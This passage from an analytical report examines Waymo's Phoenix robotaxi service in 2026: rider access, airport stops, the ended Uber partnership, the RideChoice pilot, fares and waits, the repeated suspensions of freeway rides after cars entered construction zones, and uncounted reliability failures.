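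Some of those reasons are probably practical. Except for downtown Phoenix in 2022, Waymo has mostly grown outward from territory it already served. A new neighbourhood on the edge gives existing riders more places to go, and cars already nearby can serve it. An isolated zone in the far West Valley would have neither advantage at first.

The August 2026 expansion also had a practical benefit because it brought the service boundary closer to Waymo's Mesa plant. It suggests that Waymo wants to serve more than airports and resorts, since Gilbert and Chandler are largely residential suburbs.

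Linssen, Mesa's technology chief, told Axios that it made sense for Waymo to begin with downtown, which the city informally calls its arts and innovation district. Waymo opened a service station in Mesa a year later and extended its downtown coverage twice more. But the city wanted Waymo to expand to the west, and the 55 square miles added in August were mainly in Chandler and Gilbert.

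## Who can get a ride, where and how fast

A Phoenix resident who lives inside Waymo's service area may still be unable to get a useful ride. Rider access means whether a given person can get a given trip at a given time on acceptable terms. In Phoenix, access requires all six of the following conditions. Both ends of the trip must be inside the service area, the rider must have an eligible account, and the car must have a permitted place to stop near each end. A car must also be available, the wait and route must be acceptable, and the fare must be affordable.

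Suppose an adult is considering two trips on a weekday evening, both starting and ending inside the service area. One is three miles within central Phoenix. The other is about 30 miles, from Desert Ridge in north Phoenix to Chandler. The distances, times and prices below are hypothetical, but the evidence in the last column is real.

| Condition | Short central trip | Trip across the valley | Public Phoenix evidence |
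|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends inside the map | Yes | Yes | Anyone can check an address in the app |
| Eligible account | Yes | Yes | Waymo's account rules |
| Permitted stop | One-minute walk | Four-minute walk | Airport rules, but no general record |
| Available car | Yes | Yes | No published figure |
| Wait and route | 5-minute wait, 12-minute ride | 12-minute wait, 80-minute ride | A small pilot from 2019–20 |
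| Fare | $13, against $12 with Uber | $58, against $52 with Uber | Individual quotes in the apps |

On these numbers, the rider would probably take Waymo for the short trip but not the long one, though the map shows both as equally available. Waymo has suspended freeway rides, while an Uber driver could use the freeway and finish the long trip in perhaps 40 minutes.

The service area, account rules and permitted stops rarely change from day to day, so a regular rider soon learns whether they allow a trip. Car availability, waits and fares can change within minutes. Suppose a car is free 95% of the time, and the wait and the fare are each acceptable 90% of the time. If these three conditions were independent, the rider would get an acceptable trip 77% of the time. In practice, they would tend to fail together, such as on a busy Saturday night, so the figure would be higher, but at most 90%.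 Between 10% and 23% of requests would therefore fail, even though each condition is usually met.

### Who can have an account

Waymo's cars carried passengers in downtown Phoenix before most residents could book one. *Waymo's driverless vehicles are picking up passengers in downtown Phoenix* (Hawkins) described driverless trips there in August 2022, three months before Waymo opened the zone to the public. In early November, Waymo's invited "Trusted Testers" could travel between downtown and the airport with a company employee in the car. By mid-December Waymo had removed the employee and anyone could book that trip, according to State Aviation Journal's *Phoenix Sky Harbor Becomes First Airport in the World to Offer Waymo*.

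Adults no longer need an invitation to ride. Waymo also offers teen accounts, which began in Phoenix and reached Nashville in September 2026. Under the terms Waymo announced for Nashville, people aged 13 to 17 can have an account if it is linked to a parent's or guardian's. Parents can follow the trip and receive the receipt, and specially trained support agents handle problems.

The same announcement describes a study of summer interns that Waymo ran with the Legacy Institute and the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley, a Phoenix-area youth organisation. The share of interns reporting stress fell from 86% to 43% when Waymo was available for commuting. The announcement gives no sample size, and the study could have included as few as seven interns, since six out of seven rounds to 86% and three out of seven to 43%. The announcement also mentions no comparison group, so the result does not show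 whether Waymo was the cause. Interns may become less stressed as the summer goes on, and free Uber rides might have worked just as well.

### Getting to and from the airports

Waymo's first public stop at Phoenix Sky Harbor was a station on the PHX Sky Train, a free train that connects to the terminals. Waymo began serving the terminals at all hours 20 months later.

| Date | Where the cars stopped | Who could use the stop |
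|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 44th Street Sky Train station | Trusted Testers, with a Waymo employee aboard |
| December 2022 | 44th Street Sky Train station | Anyone |
| May 2023 | 24th Street Sky Train station added | Anyone |
| December 2023 | Terminals 3 and 4, overnight only | Selected riders |
| June 2024 | Terminals 3 and 4 | All riders from 10 pm to 6 am, Waymo employees at any time |
| August 2024 | Terminals 3 and 4 | Anyone, at any time |

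Even the invited testers paid for their rides, and they could book at any hour (Baker, 2022, *Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport introduces autonomous airport pickup service*). Waymo added the second station when it doubled the service area (Waymo, 2023). When terminal stops began, the company was still testing the service in what it called a "very complex driving environment" (Ryan, 2023, *Waymo driverless vehicles starts overnight curbside service at Sky Harbor airport*).

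Terminal service was limited to overnight hours. In June 2024, Waymo employees could already use the terminals around the clock, but everyone else had to take the train during the day. Waymo opened the terminals fully on 27 August, as The Copper Courier's *Self-driving Waymo cars now providing 24/7 curbside service at Phoenix Sky Harbor* reported.

Waymo's *Phoenix airport service* puts the train ride at five minutes, with a departure every three to five minutes. Using a station instead of a terminal stop therefore adds about seven minutes on average, plus the walking, which is a noticeable but not huge difference for a traveller with luggage. As of September 2025, Waymo used the outer kerb on level 1 of the terminals, near arrivals, for both drop-offs and pickups, so a departing passenger might have to go up to another level before checking in.

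The Washington Times (2024) reported that Waymo expected to pass 100,000 airport rides in the week it opened the terminals fully. That averages about 1,100 a week since December 2022. By then Waymo was completing thousands a week, so use had grown as access widened, although the company was also adding territory during that time. The count doesn't include travellers who asked for a car and gave up.

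Phoenix-Mesa Gateway, the smaller airport in the southeast, apparently still has no Waymo service. In October, McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* mentioned existing service at the Sky Harbor and San Francisco airports, but not at Gateway. This is weak evidence because the article also omitted Scottsdale Airpark, which Waymo serves. A traveller should check the app before counting on a ride from Gateway.

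### Waymo cars in the Uber app

From October 2023 to May 2026, people in Phoenix could book a Waymo car through Uber's app. Waymo and Uber had announced the arrangement in May 2023 as a multi-year partnership covering passenger rides and local deliveries. Waymo (2023) promised only "a set number" of vehicles and continued to offer rides through its own app.

A passenger who requested an ordinary Uber might be offered a Waymo if the route lay inside Waymo's territory and one of the dedicated cars was free, according to Intelligent Transport's *Waymo's autonomous service now available for Uber customers in Metro Phoenix* (2023). Passengers could change a setting to improve their chances, but they couldn't insist on a robotaxi. They could also decline one and take a human driver. The fare was the same either way, according to Engadget's *Uber starts offering fully autonomous Waymo rides in Phoenix*.

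If Waymo had no car nearby or the destination was outside its service area, Uber could send a human driver in response to the same request. In the same situation, a rider using Waymo's own app has to request a new ride from another company. Booking through Uber was therefore better for someone who just needed to get home, but worse for someone who specifically wanted a driverless car.

Waymo and Uber added food delivery through Uber Eats in April 2024, starting with selected businesses in Chandler, Tempe and Mesa (Waymo, 2024), and ended it in May 2025. The passenger service ended a year later, but the public didn't hear about it until 29 June 2026, so some accounts date the split to June. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reported that riders had already noticed the cars were missing from Uber.

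Uber said the contract had reached its end date, according to Quartz (2026). Its spokesperson called Phoenix "an intentionally limited deployment" of "just over a dozen vehicles" and said it had helped the company set up in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo called it a productive pilot that had completed hundreds of thousands of trips. Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, which also handles DoorDash deliveries and public transit trips with the company Via, according to TTNews' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*. Babu wrote for Reuters that Uber was preparing to work with another robotaxi company in Phoenix but had not named it.

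These statements are compatible, but neither explains why the companies chose not to renew. One plausible reason is that Waymo no longer needed Uber's customers in Phoenix, the only city where it offered rides through both its own app and Uber's. By 2026, Waymo had been building its own customer base there for years.

A dozen or so cars could have completed "hundreds of thousands" of trips, though that is a lot for so few. Thirteen cars working every day for 31 months would need to average about 16 trips each per day to reach 200,000. Waymo's whole fleet averaged about 18, based on the roughly 4,000 vehicles and 500,000 weekly trips Quartz reported. The Phoenix total was therefore probably not far above 200,000, unless Uber's count of the cars is too low.

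The end of the Uber arrangement changed very little for most riders. Waymo's Phoenix cars drove about 127,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026. Even if each car covered 250 miles a day, that would take about 500 cars, so the Uber group was perhaps 2% or 3% of the fleet. Returning those cars to Waymo's app would hardly shorten waits. The change mainly affected Uber customers who liked being matched with a Waymo, who now need a second app and may pay a different fare.

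### What the RideChoice pilot found

The most detailed outside study of waits and satisfaction in Phoenix predates the public driverless service. *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) examined a pilot that ran from 15 September 2019 to 15 March 2020. Valley Metro, the regional transit agency, subsidises taxi, Uber and Lyft trips for older people and people with disabilities through its RideChoice programme. During the pilot, volunteers in the East Valley could also choose Waymo for a flat $3. Every Waymo ride had a safety driver aboard.

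The researchers, from Arizona State University, surveyed 51 people before the pilot, 35 as it was ending in March and April 2020, and 39 in May and June. They also held focus groups and analysed records of 1,131 Waymo trips by 30 people.

The university study was not fully independent of Waymo. The Federal Transit Administration (2021), which helped pay for the work, names Waymo as one of the three organisations that conducted the research. Waymo also supplied its own trip records. Participants were volunteers who received incentives for riding with Waymo, and they were younger on average than other RideChoice users.

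Among people who had used Waymo, 92.6% were satisfied with the wait for their latest Waymo ride, compared with 65.4% for their latest trip with the programme's other providers. Waymo's reported waits were also shorter. Half of the focus-group riders said its vans arrived much faster than Uber or Lyft, and one attributed this to the large number of vans near her home.

Those waits are a poor guide to waits in 2026. Waymo One had only about 1,500 members in March 2020, so few people were competing for the vans. Now any adult can request a car, and the service area is more than three times as large. The fleet is also much bigger, and without current figures we can't tell which change has affected waits more.

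The pilot is more useful as evidence about the service area. Every participant lived inside the area, which was then about 100 square miles, but 23% of respondents to the second survey had never taken a Waymo ride. Their comments suggest that most of them wanted to go somewhere outside it. Some lived near the eastern edge, and many of their usual destinations were just beyond it. Among those who did ride, 46% strongly agreed that Waymo let them go where they needed to, compared with 80% for the other providers. Stopher and colleagues attribute the difference to the service area. The area is much larger now, but people near its edge probably have the same problem.

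The evaluation reports that, in the final survey, 93.3% of Waymo users agreed that the other providers were reliable and 79.2% agreed that Waymo was. The difference was not statistically significant, and the labels may be swapped. Thirty people in that survey had ridden with Waymo, and 24 of them had also used another provider in the past year. The 93.3% figure matches 28 of the 30 Waymo riders, while 79.2% matches 19 of the 24 who had also used another provider. Elsewhere, the evaluation puts agreement that the other providers were reliable at about 75%, which also suggests a swap. The figures therefore can't show whether riders found Waymo more or less reliable than the other providers.

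The trip records include the time, length and endpoints of each ride, but not how long the passenger waited. They also leave out failed requests, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate. Many focus-group riders complained of inefficient routes, and in a couple of extreme cases a trip that should have taken 10 minutes took more than 30.

### Disabled riders

The pilot improved access for some disabled people. Several riders valued being able to leave home without asking relatives for a lift or booking paratransit (door-to-door service for people who can't use ordinary buses) a day ahead. Almost 60% of the Waymo users surveyed were making new trips because of the pilot. The $3 fare probably helped, especially on longer journeys, where RideChoice's other providers charged an extra $2 for each mile beyond eight.

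The same riders found that a small error in the stopping place could spoil a trip. One visually impaired man asked to go to a Home Depot, but the van left him at a Wendy's across a large car park, and he had no idea where he was. Waymo's support staff sent another van to take him to the right door, but the trip may well be recorded as two completed rides. Vans also sometimes stopped across the street from a rider's home. Riders could make the van honk to help them find it, but that doesn't help a blind person judge the traffic in between. Waymo had an accessibility setting meant to deal with this, but riders still reported the problem.

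Blind and partially sighted riders also said the app became harder for them to use during the six months, which can make it difficult to book a ride even when cars are available.

Wheelchair users had more basic difficulties. The pilot admitted only people who could get in and out of a vehicle by themselves, so its high satisfaction scores leave out many of the people who find access hardest. One participant sometimes needed a power wheelchair, which the Waymo vans couldn't carry. For those trips, Waymo's support staff would have called a separate wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Another participant had to put his chair in the main part of the van, although the rear cargo area would have been easier.

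Waymo has since replaced those minivans, so the pilot is not evidence of what a wheelchair user can get today. The low floor of the newer Ojai should make it easier to step in, but someone who travels seated in a power wheelchair also needs a ramp and a way to secure the chair. If Waymo has to send a separate accessible vehicle, the wait depends on how many of those are free, so an average wait for ordinary rides would not apply.

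### Fares and waits against Uber and Lyft

The best recent comparisons of fares and waits come from California. Obi, whose app compares ride-hailing prices, first studied Waymo in San Francisco in spring 2025. It found Waymo rides cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft on average, and had the longest waits, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Seventy percent of riders who had tried Waymo preferred it anyway. People who dislike the idea of a robotaxi are less likely to have tried one, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the public would prefer Waymo.

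Obi repeated its study between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. It analysed nearly 95,000 rides across San Francisco and the South Bay and surveyed 2,002 people in states with autonomous rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

| Service | Median fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $17.25 | 5.74 minutes |
| Uber | $14.94 | 3.15 minutes |
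| Lyft | $12.99 | 5.14 minutes |

The fares come from TaxiPoint and the wait times from Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap With Uber*. Waymo's median fare was 15% higher than Uber's and 33% higher than Lyft's. The gap with Uber had roughly halved since spring, partly because Waymo cut its prices and partly because Uber and Lyft raised theirs, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*.

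Tipping could nearly close the rest of the price gap with Uber. A passenger who adds 15% to the median Uber fare pays $17.18, seven cents less than the median for Waymo, which has no driver to tip. Lyft would still be more than $2 cheaper.

Waymo's average wait was about two and a half minutes longer than Uber's, a difference most people would hardly notice, though some waits may have been much longer. Sherwood News reported that Waymo's waits outside the busiest hours had fallen and were often similar to those of its rivals. The remaining difference probably comes mostly from busy periods, when riders may have the least time to spare.

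Obi's "rides" were simulated requests, according to Particle.news. The wait times are the estimates a customer would see before booking, so they don't show whether cars arrive on time or passengers reach their destinations.

The study also suggests that fleet size strongly affects waits. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area and an average wait of 15.32 minutes, while Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars. If both companies had covered the same territory with the same share of cars idle, the square-root rule for randomly scattered cars would make Tesla's waits about 2.5 times as long as Waymo's, and they were actually 2.7 times as long. These assumptions are too rough to expect such a close match, but the result supports the idea that waits depend heavily on the number of cars per square mile.

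None of this data covers fares or waits in Phoenix. Traffic and competition there differ from San Francisco's, the service area is more spread out, and Waymo may price its rides differently. Anyone could collect comparable Phoenix quotes by requesting the same trips in all three apps at the same times. The results might differ most on long trips. In the Bay Area, Waymo's extra cost had almost disappeared on longer trips, but a Phoenix rider crossing the valley without freeways could pay about the same as with Uber and still arrive much later.

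## Freeway rides: offered, withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

Avoiding freeways can make a long trip across Phoenix much slower. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 21-mile race between a Tesla and a Waymo that a YouTuber staged in 2023, soon after Waymo doubled its Phoenix service area. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo avoided freeways and took nearly 55.

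One race doesn't give a typical figure, and the YouTuber may have picked a route that made the difference obvious. But Waymo's own example is similar. *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) estimated that a trip from Sky Harbor to northern Scottsdale could be "50% faster" by State Route 101 than on city streets. That could mean the freeway trip takes half as long or, if the figure refers to speed, two-thirds as long.

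In the race, the Tesla averaged about 48 miles per hour and the Waymo about 23. At those speeds, a rider can travel 24 miles in half an hour by freeway but only about 11 without freeways. When Waymo takes its cars off the freeways, the service area stays the same and short trips hardly change, but much of the area takes too long to reach for someone who starts near the edge.

Slower trips also keep cars occupied longer, so waits could rise even for people who never use a freeway. If the average trip takes 15 minutes and one trip in ten takes 29 minutes longer without freeways, as in the race, the fleet needs about a fifth more driving time to serve the same riders. The actual effect is unknown because Waymo doesn't publish how many Phoenix trips used freeways.

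### From employees to selected customers

Waymo's cars could drive on freeways long before they could carry customers there. According to Lee, the Google project that became Waymo had a system that could do it by 2013 with an employee supervising. The hard part was operating without that employee, even though freeways are simpler than city streets in many ways, since a car rarely meets pedestrians, cyclists or four-way intersections.

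Speed probably explains much of the difficulty. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a scene can stop and request help from a remote agent. At 65 miles per hour, it would travel nearly 480 feet if the agent took five seconds to answer. Stopping in a freeway lane to wait is also dangerous.

In January 2024 Waymo announced that its employees would start taking driverless trips on Phoenix freeways, and that customers would "soon" follow. Customers waited 22 months, until 12 November 2025, when the company opened freeway trips to "a growing number of public riders" in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). Employees and their guests had been riding on freeways for more than a year by then.

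Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", as quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo to begin service on Phoenix freeways* (2025). One of its engineers, Pierre Kreitmann, was more confident five months before Waymo's cars began driving into closed roadworks. According to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), he told reporters that Waymo had studied rare freeway events, including flooding and animals running across the road, and had "made sure the Waymo driver can handle them all".

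Many Phoenix customers never had the freeway option. Waymo's help page *Freeway routes* said in spring 2026 that access was limited and that riders could join an interest list in the app. Even approved riders did not always travel by freeway, because Waymo could plan another route around heavy traffic or take the car off the freeway during the trip. The company used freeways only when they were "meaningfully faster", Lee reports, and its cars kept to the speed limit except in rare situations.

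| Period | Driverless freeway trips in Phoenix | Who could take them |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to November 2025 | Running | Employees, later with guests |
| 12 November 2025 to about 20 April 2026 | Running | Customers approved by Waymo |
| Late April to mid-May 2026 | Restricted, then apparently restored | Not disclosed |
| 19 May to 24 June 2026 | Suspended | No customers |
| 25 June to 28 July 2026 | Resuming, though Waymo did not say where | Not disclosed |
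| 29 July to 10 November 2026 | Running | Customers approved by Waymo |
| Since 11 November 2026 | Suspended, except for tests with a specialist at the wheel | No customers |

### Thirteen cars in closed roadworks

The most detailed account of the spring failures is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 17 June and amended on 2 July. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents the next day, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

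Highway crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars away without relying on them to read the signs. It was already doing something like this in California, where it told Bay Area riders soon after the freeway launch that particular road projects might change their routes. In April, Waymo evidently missed the Phoenix closures or failed to act on them, and its cars then failed to recognise the signs.

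Waymo gave no end date for the April restriction and did not say which cities it covered. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes it as a suspension of highway operations in Phoenix. The suspension probably lasted less than a month, because *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) lists Phoenix among the places where Waymo halted freeway rides in May.

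On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed off the lane beside them. The Phoenix cars had instead passed a closed ramp. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For example, a car might move away from a truck drifting towards it and treat a gap between two cones as the safest place to go.

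One passenger posted on 19 May that the car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (SFist, 2026). According to SFist, a second video shows a remote operator taking over the car before the trouble began. Waymo had told Senator Markey in February that it never used remote driving, so the video more likely shows an agent giving the car advice. If so, a human was already involved in the trip and did not prevent what followed. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* mentions a rider who expected to die and was offered three free rides.

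Waymo responded in May that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". That would be about 380,000 times over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, with one failure in every 29,000. This probably understates the failure rate on freeways, because the 10,000 appears to include roadworks on ordinary streets, where the cars do most of their driving.

The average also doesn't show that 12 of the 13 failures fell on two days, when several cars probably met the same closure and made the same mistake. Cars that share software can keep repeating a mistake until someone at the company notices, whereas a human driver who misreads a sign usually makes that mistake alone.

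### The recall and its remedy

Waymo defined the defect as a risk that the car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". The recall covers 3,871 driving systems across the country, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. This means that they all ran software that could allow the behavior, not that every car had driven into a construction zone.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* notes that the recall covers Waymo's fifth-generation system, which runs its Jaguars. The newer Ojai vans use the sixth-generation system. According to the filing, the systems left out of the recall could not drive on freeways without a human, so a Phoenix rider who was sent an Ojai that June probably couldn't have taken a freeway even if Waymo had been offering freeway rides.

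Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, the company described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update once it was in place. According to the July version, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside a zone, and improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed how it identifies planned roadworks and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. Waymo evidently did not expect better recognition to keep every car out, since slowing down inside a zone and remote help are useful only after a car has entered.

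### Who was riding before the public return

Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. On 29 July it announced that freeway trips were returning that day in Phoenix and "soon" in Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). As before, riders had to join the interest list and wait for approval.

The two dates are nearly five weeks apart, and Waymo has not explained who was in the cars during that time. The filing mentions operations but doesn't mention passengers. The cars most likely carried employees, since Waymo had used them to test freeway trips before the original launch, and some cars may have been empty. Waymo could also have let a few approved customers back early without announcing it. The first cars returned four days before Waymo finished updating the fleet, so it presumably started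 with cars that already had the new software.

If only employees were riding, Waymo tested the remedy in driverless cars for more than a month before exposing customers to it, but if customers were riding, some of them were part of the trial, perhaps without knowing it.

Waymo announced that it was resuming freeway driving everywhere it had offered it, "including areas with construction", according to a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Keeping the cars off freeways with active roadworks would have cost riders some time, but the cars would have encountered far fewer cones.

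### The California order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

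On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running or testing them on any freeway there. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, calling the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. He said the incursions had continued after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

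The traffic break was a different problem from the construction closure. Waymo's June update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Interstate 280 detected no construction, that improvement may not have applied. The incident is therefore weak evidence of whether the recall remedy worked, but it suggests that the remedy was too narrow.

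Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions". That matters for judging the harm done, but it doesn't address the regulator's concern about what could happen to people working behind the cones. Potter reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept for the construction zones, given the 13 earlier cases and a recall meant to prevent more.

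The California restriction has no end date. Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. The department will then decide whether the cars can return.

### How Phoenix lost its freeway routes

California's DMV has no authority in Arizona, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of the California order while it reviewed its performance. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company would not say how long the suspension would last. By late November, Waymo had not announced a return.

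Phoenix riders may have had little explanation at first. The California order did not become public until 17 November, six days after Waymo stopped the rides. A week later, Waymo's rider announcements page still listed the freeway launch but did not mention the May and November suspensions or the July return. Waymo may have told affected riders in the app, which in any case shows the route and expected arrival time before they book.

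Arizona authorities appear to have taken no public action over the freeway incidents, in April or since. The state's transportation department asked motorists to slow down and stay alert near roadworks on 20 April, the day after five of the Phoenix incursions, but the appeal was for a national awareness week, so the timing was probably a coincidence (ADOT, 2026). In November Waymo said it was working with the California DMV "and other state officials", but did not say which states.

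Arizona has issued no public order, so the known decisions about Phoenix freeways were all Waymo's, although state officials may have spoken to the company privately. Waymo could restore the routes in Phoenix before California is satisfied, or keep them closed after those in California reopen.

News reports in November counted two freeway stoppages in 2026, but Phoenix probably had three, including the April restriction. Between the launch on 12 November 2025 and the latest suspension, approved Phoenix riders could use freeways on fewer than 293 of 364 days (80%), since that count still includes the days lost in April and May. Waymo's surface-street service kept running during the stoppages, so most riders could still get home, but someone who relied on a half-hour freeway commute might have needed nearly an hour.

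### Working safeguards or a failed fix

Waymo's defenders can point out that its internal checks led it to stop. In April and May, its safety committee met within a day of each large group of incursions and restricted freeway driving. The company then filed a recall, changed its software and, in November, suspended rides well beyond the jurisdiction of the regulator that had acted. The filing does not describe any of its 13 incursions as a collision.

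The first Phoenix car drove into roadworks on 11 April. The other five incursions came eight days later, and the committee did not begin its review until after them. An immediate restriction would have prevented those five. In November, Waymo seems not to have repeated the quick response it made in the spring. It kept offering freeway rides for six days after the Burlingame incident and stopped on the day the DMV acted. It may have taken smaller precautions before then, but the public accounts mention none.

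Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks people expect too much of the technology. "You get in it, you expect it to work perfectly," he told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is fair in general, but the DMV was asking only that the cars stay out of lanes where people are working, and Waymo had already recalled its fleet for failing to do so.

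The June remedy clearly didn't eliminate incursions, though it may have made them rarer. The number of cars involved fell from 13 in the spring to three in November, which seems to support this, but cars that follow one another into the same closure shouldn't count as separate failures. Counted by day, incursions occurred on three of the 188 days from the launch to the May suspension, and on one of the 105 days from the July return to the November suspension.

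At the spring rate, about 1.7 such days would have been expected in the later period. If they occurred at random, there would be roughly a 50% chance of seeing one or none even if the remedy had done nothing. The calculation is rough, because the amount of freeway driving probably changed and Waymo and the DMV may not have described every incursion, but it shows that the fall from 13 cars to three is weak evidence of improvement. Better evidence would be how many freeway closures the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many they entered, but Waymo has not published these figures.

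## Reliability on the road: failures that crash counts miss

Waymo's recall filing describes no collision in any of the 13 freeway incursions of spring 2026, so crash statistics probably omit them all. Most service failures on ordinary streets also go uncounted because they involve no collision.

Five measures would cover most of service reliability, from the request for a car to the drop-off.

| Measure | Calculation | How it could mislead |
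|---|---|---|
| Request acceptance | Share of requests inside the service area for which Waymo confirms a car | Leaves out people who see a long wait and close the app |
| On-time pick-up | Share of confirmed trips where the car arrives within five minutes of the time first quoted | Looks better if Waymo uses a revised estimate instead |
| Trip completion | Share of started trips that reach the requested stop with the software driving throughout | Looks better if it includes trips that an employee had to finish |
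| Unplanned stops | Stops of more than two minutes that traffic doesn't explain, per thousand trips | Leaves out cars that keep moving but get nowhere |
| Recovery time | Minutes from the moment a car gets stuck until its rider is on the way again or the road is clear | An average can hide a few very long delays |

The time limits are examples. Others would be reasonable, provided that whoever does the measuring chooses them before seeing the data.

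Even if Waymo completed 99.5% of its trips, about 2,500 would fail every week, since it provides about 500,000 a week nationally. Its actual completion rate isn't public, although the company seems to have internal service targets. In late 2024 a spokesperson said that Waymo "sets expectations for service quality based on rapid response times" and adjusts its staffing to meet them, according to ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* The spokesperson didn't specify the response times.

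These measures cover only the passenger's trip, but a failure can also harm people outside the car. They would miss an empty car that gets stuck at a junction and blocks an ambulance, or a car that drives on the wrong side of the road but still delivers its passenger on time. A complete record would also count how often the cars obstruct other people and how often they create danger without a collision.

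| Event | Effect on a rider | Effect on other people | Waymo in a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, cones in Chandler | Long delay, and an employee finished the drive | Blocked road | No |
| December 2023, towed pickup | None reported | Damage to the pickup's owner, if any, not reported | Yes, twice |
| May 2024, utility pole | Failed pick-up | None reported | Yes |
| June 2024, wrong-way car | None reported | Danger to oncoming traffic | None reported |
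| December 2024, circling car | Five-minute delay | None reported | None reported |
| January 2026, light-rail tracks | Passenger fled the car | Possible danger to train passengers | None reported |
| June 2026, police manhunt | Car was empty | Distraction for armed officers | None reported |
| 16 November 2026, Van Buren Street | Interrupted trip for anyone aboard | Three people in hospital | Yes, while stopped |
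| 20 November 2026, police tape | Car was empty | Interruption at a crash scene | None reported |

The Van Buren Street crash did the most harm, but it is little evidence of bad driving by Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reports that an oncoming vehicle travelling at speed hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo. A reliability record should still include any trip the crash cut short and note the cause separately.

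### Cones in Chandler and circles in Scottsdale

In 2021 a Waymo car carrying Joel Johnson, who posts videos of his rides on YouTube, tried to turn right in Chandler into a lane closed off with cones. It stopped halfway between lanes, then backed up and blocked a whole lane, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. Waymo sent a roadside crew within minutes, but the car repeatedly drove away from the crew, according to BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*. The car got stuck again further down the road, where an employee caught up and drove Johnson to his destination. The trip lasted 41 minutes, according to ABC 17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

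The software wasn't the only thing that failed. Waymo told Johnson that a remote specialist had given the car "incorrect guidance", which made it harder for the car to get back on its route. The roadside crew also seems to have had no reliable way to keep the car still while they walked up to it.

Waymo called this an "unusual situation" and maintained that the taxi had operated safely throughout. The car hit nothing, so a crash count would not include the incident. But the car had blocked a road open to traffic and then moved off unexpectedly as a worker approached on the roadside, which is dangerous even if nobody gets hurt.

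Johnson reached his destination in the same car. If Waymo logs such a trip as completed, its completion rate will miss the failures that matter most to riders. Recovery time can also understate a failure if it only counts how long staff take to arrive. On a help page archived in 2024, Waymo promised that roadside staff would reach a stranded rider "within a few minutes". Staff in Chandler roughly kept that promise, but Johnson still had to wait for them to catch the car.

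Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was on his way to Sky Harbor in December 2024 when his car began circling in a Scottsdale car park. It went round eight times, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Traps Passenger in Dizzying Loop*. Support agents contacted him during the ride but couldn't control the car, and told him to use the app to fix the problem. He caught his flight, dizzy and frustrated, as Bacon reported in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*.

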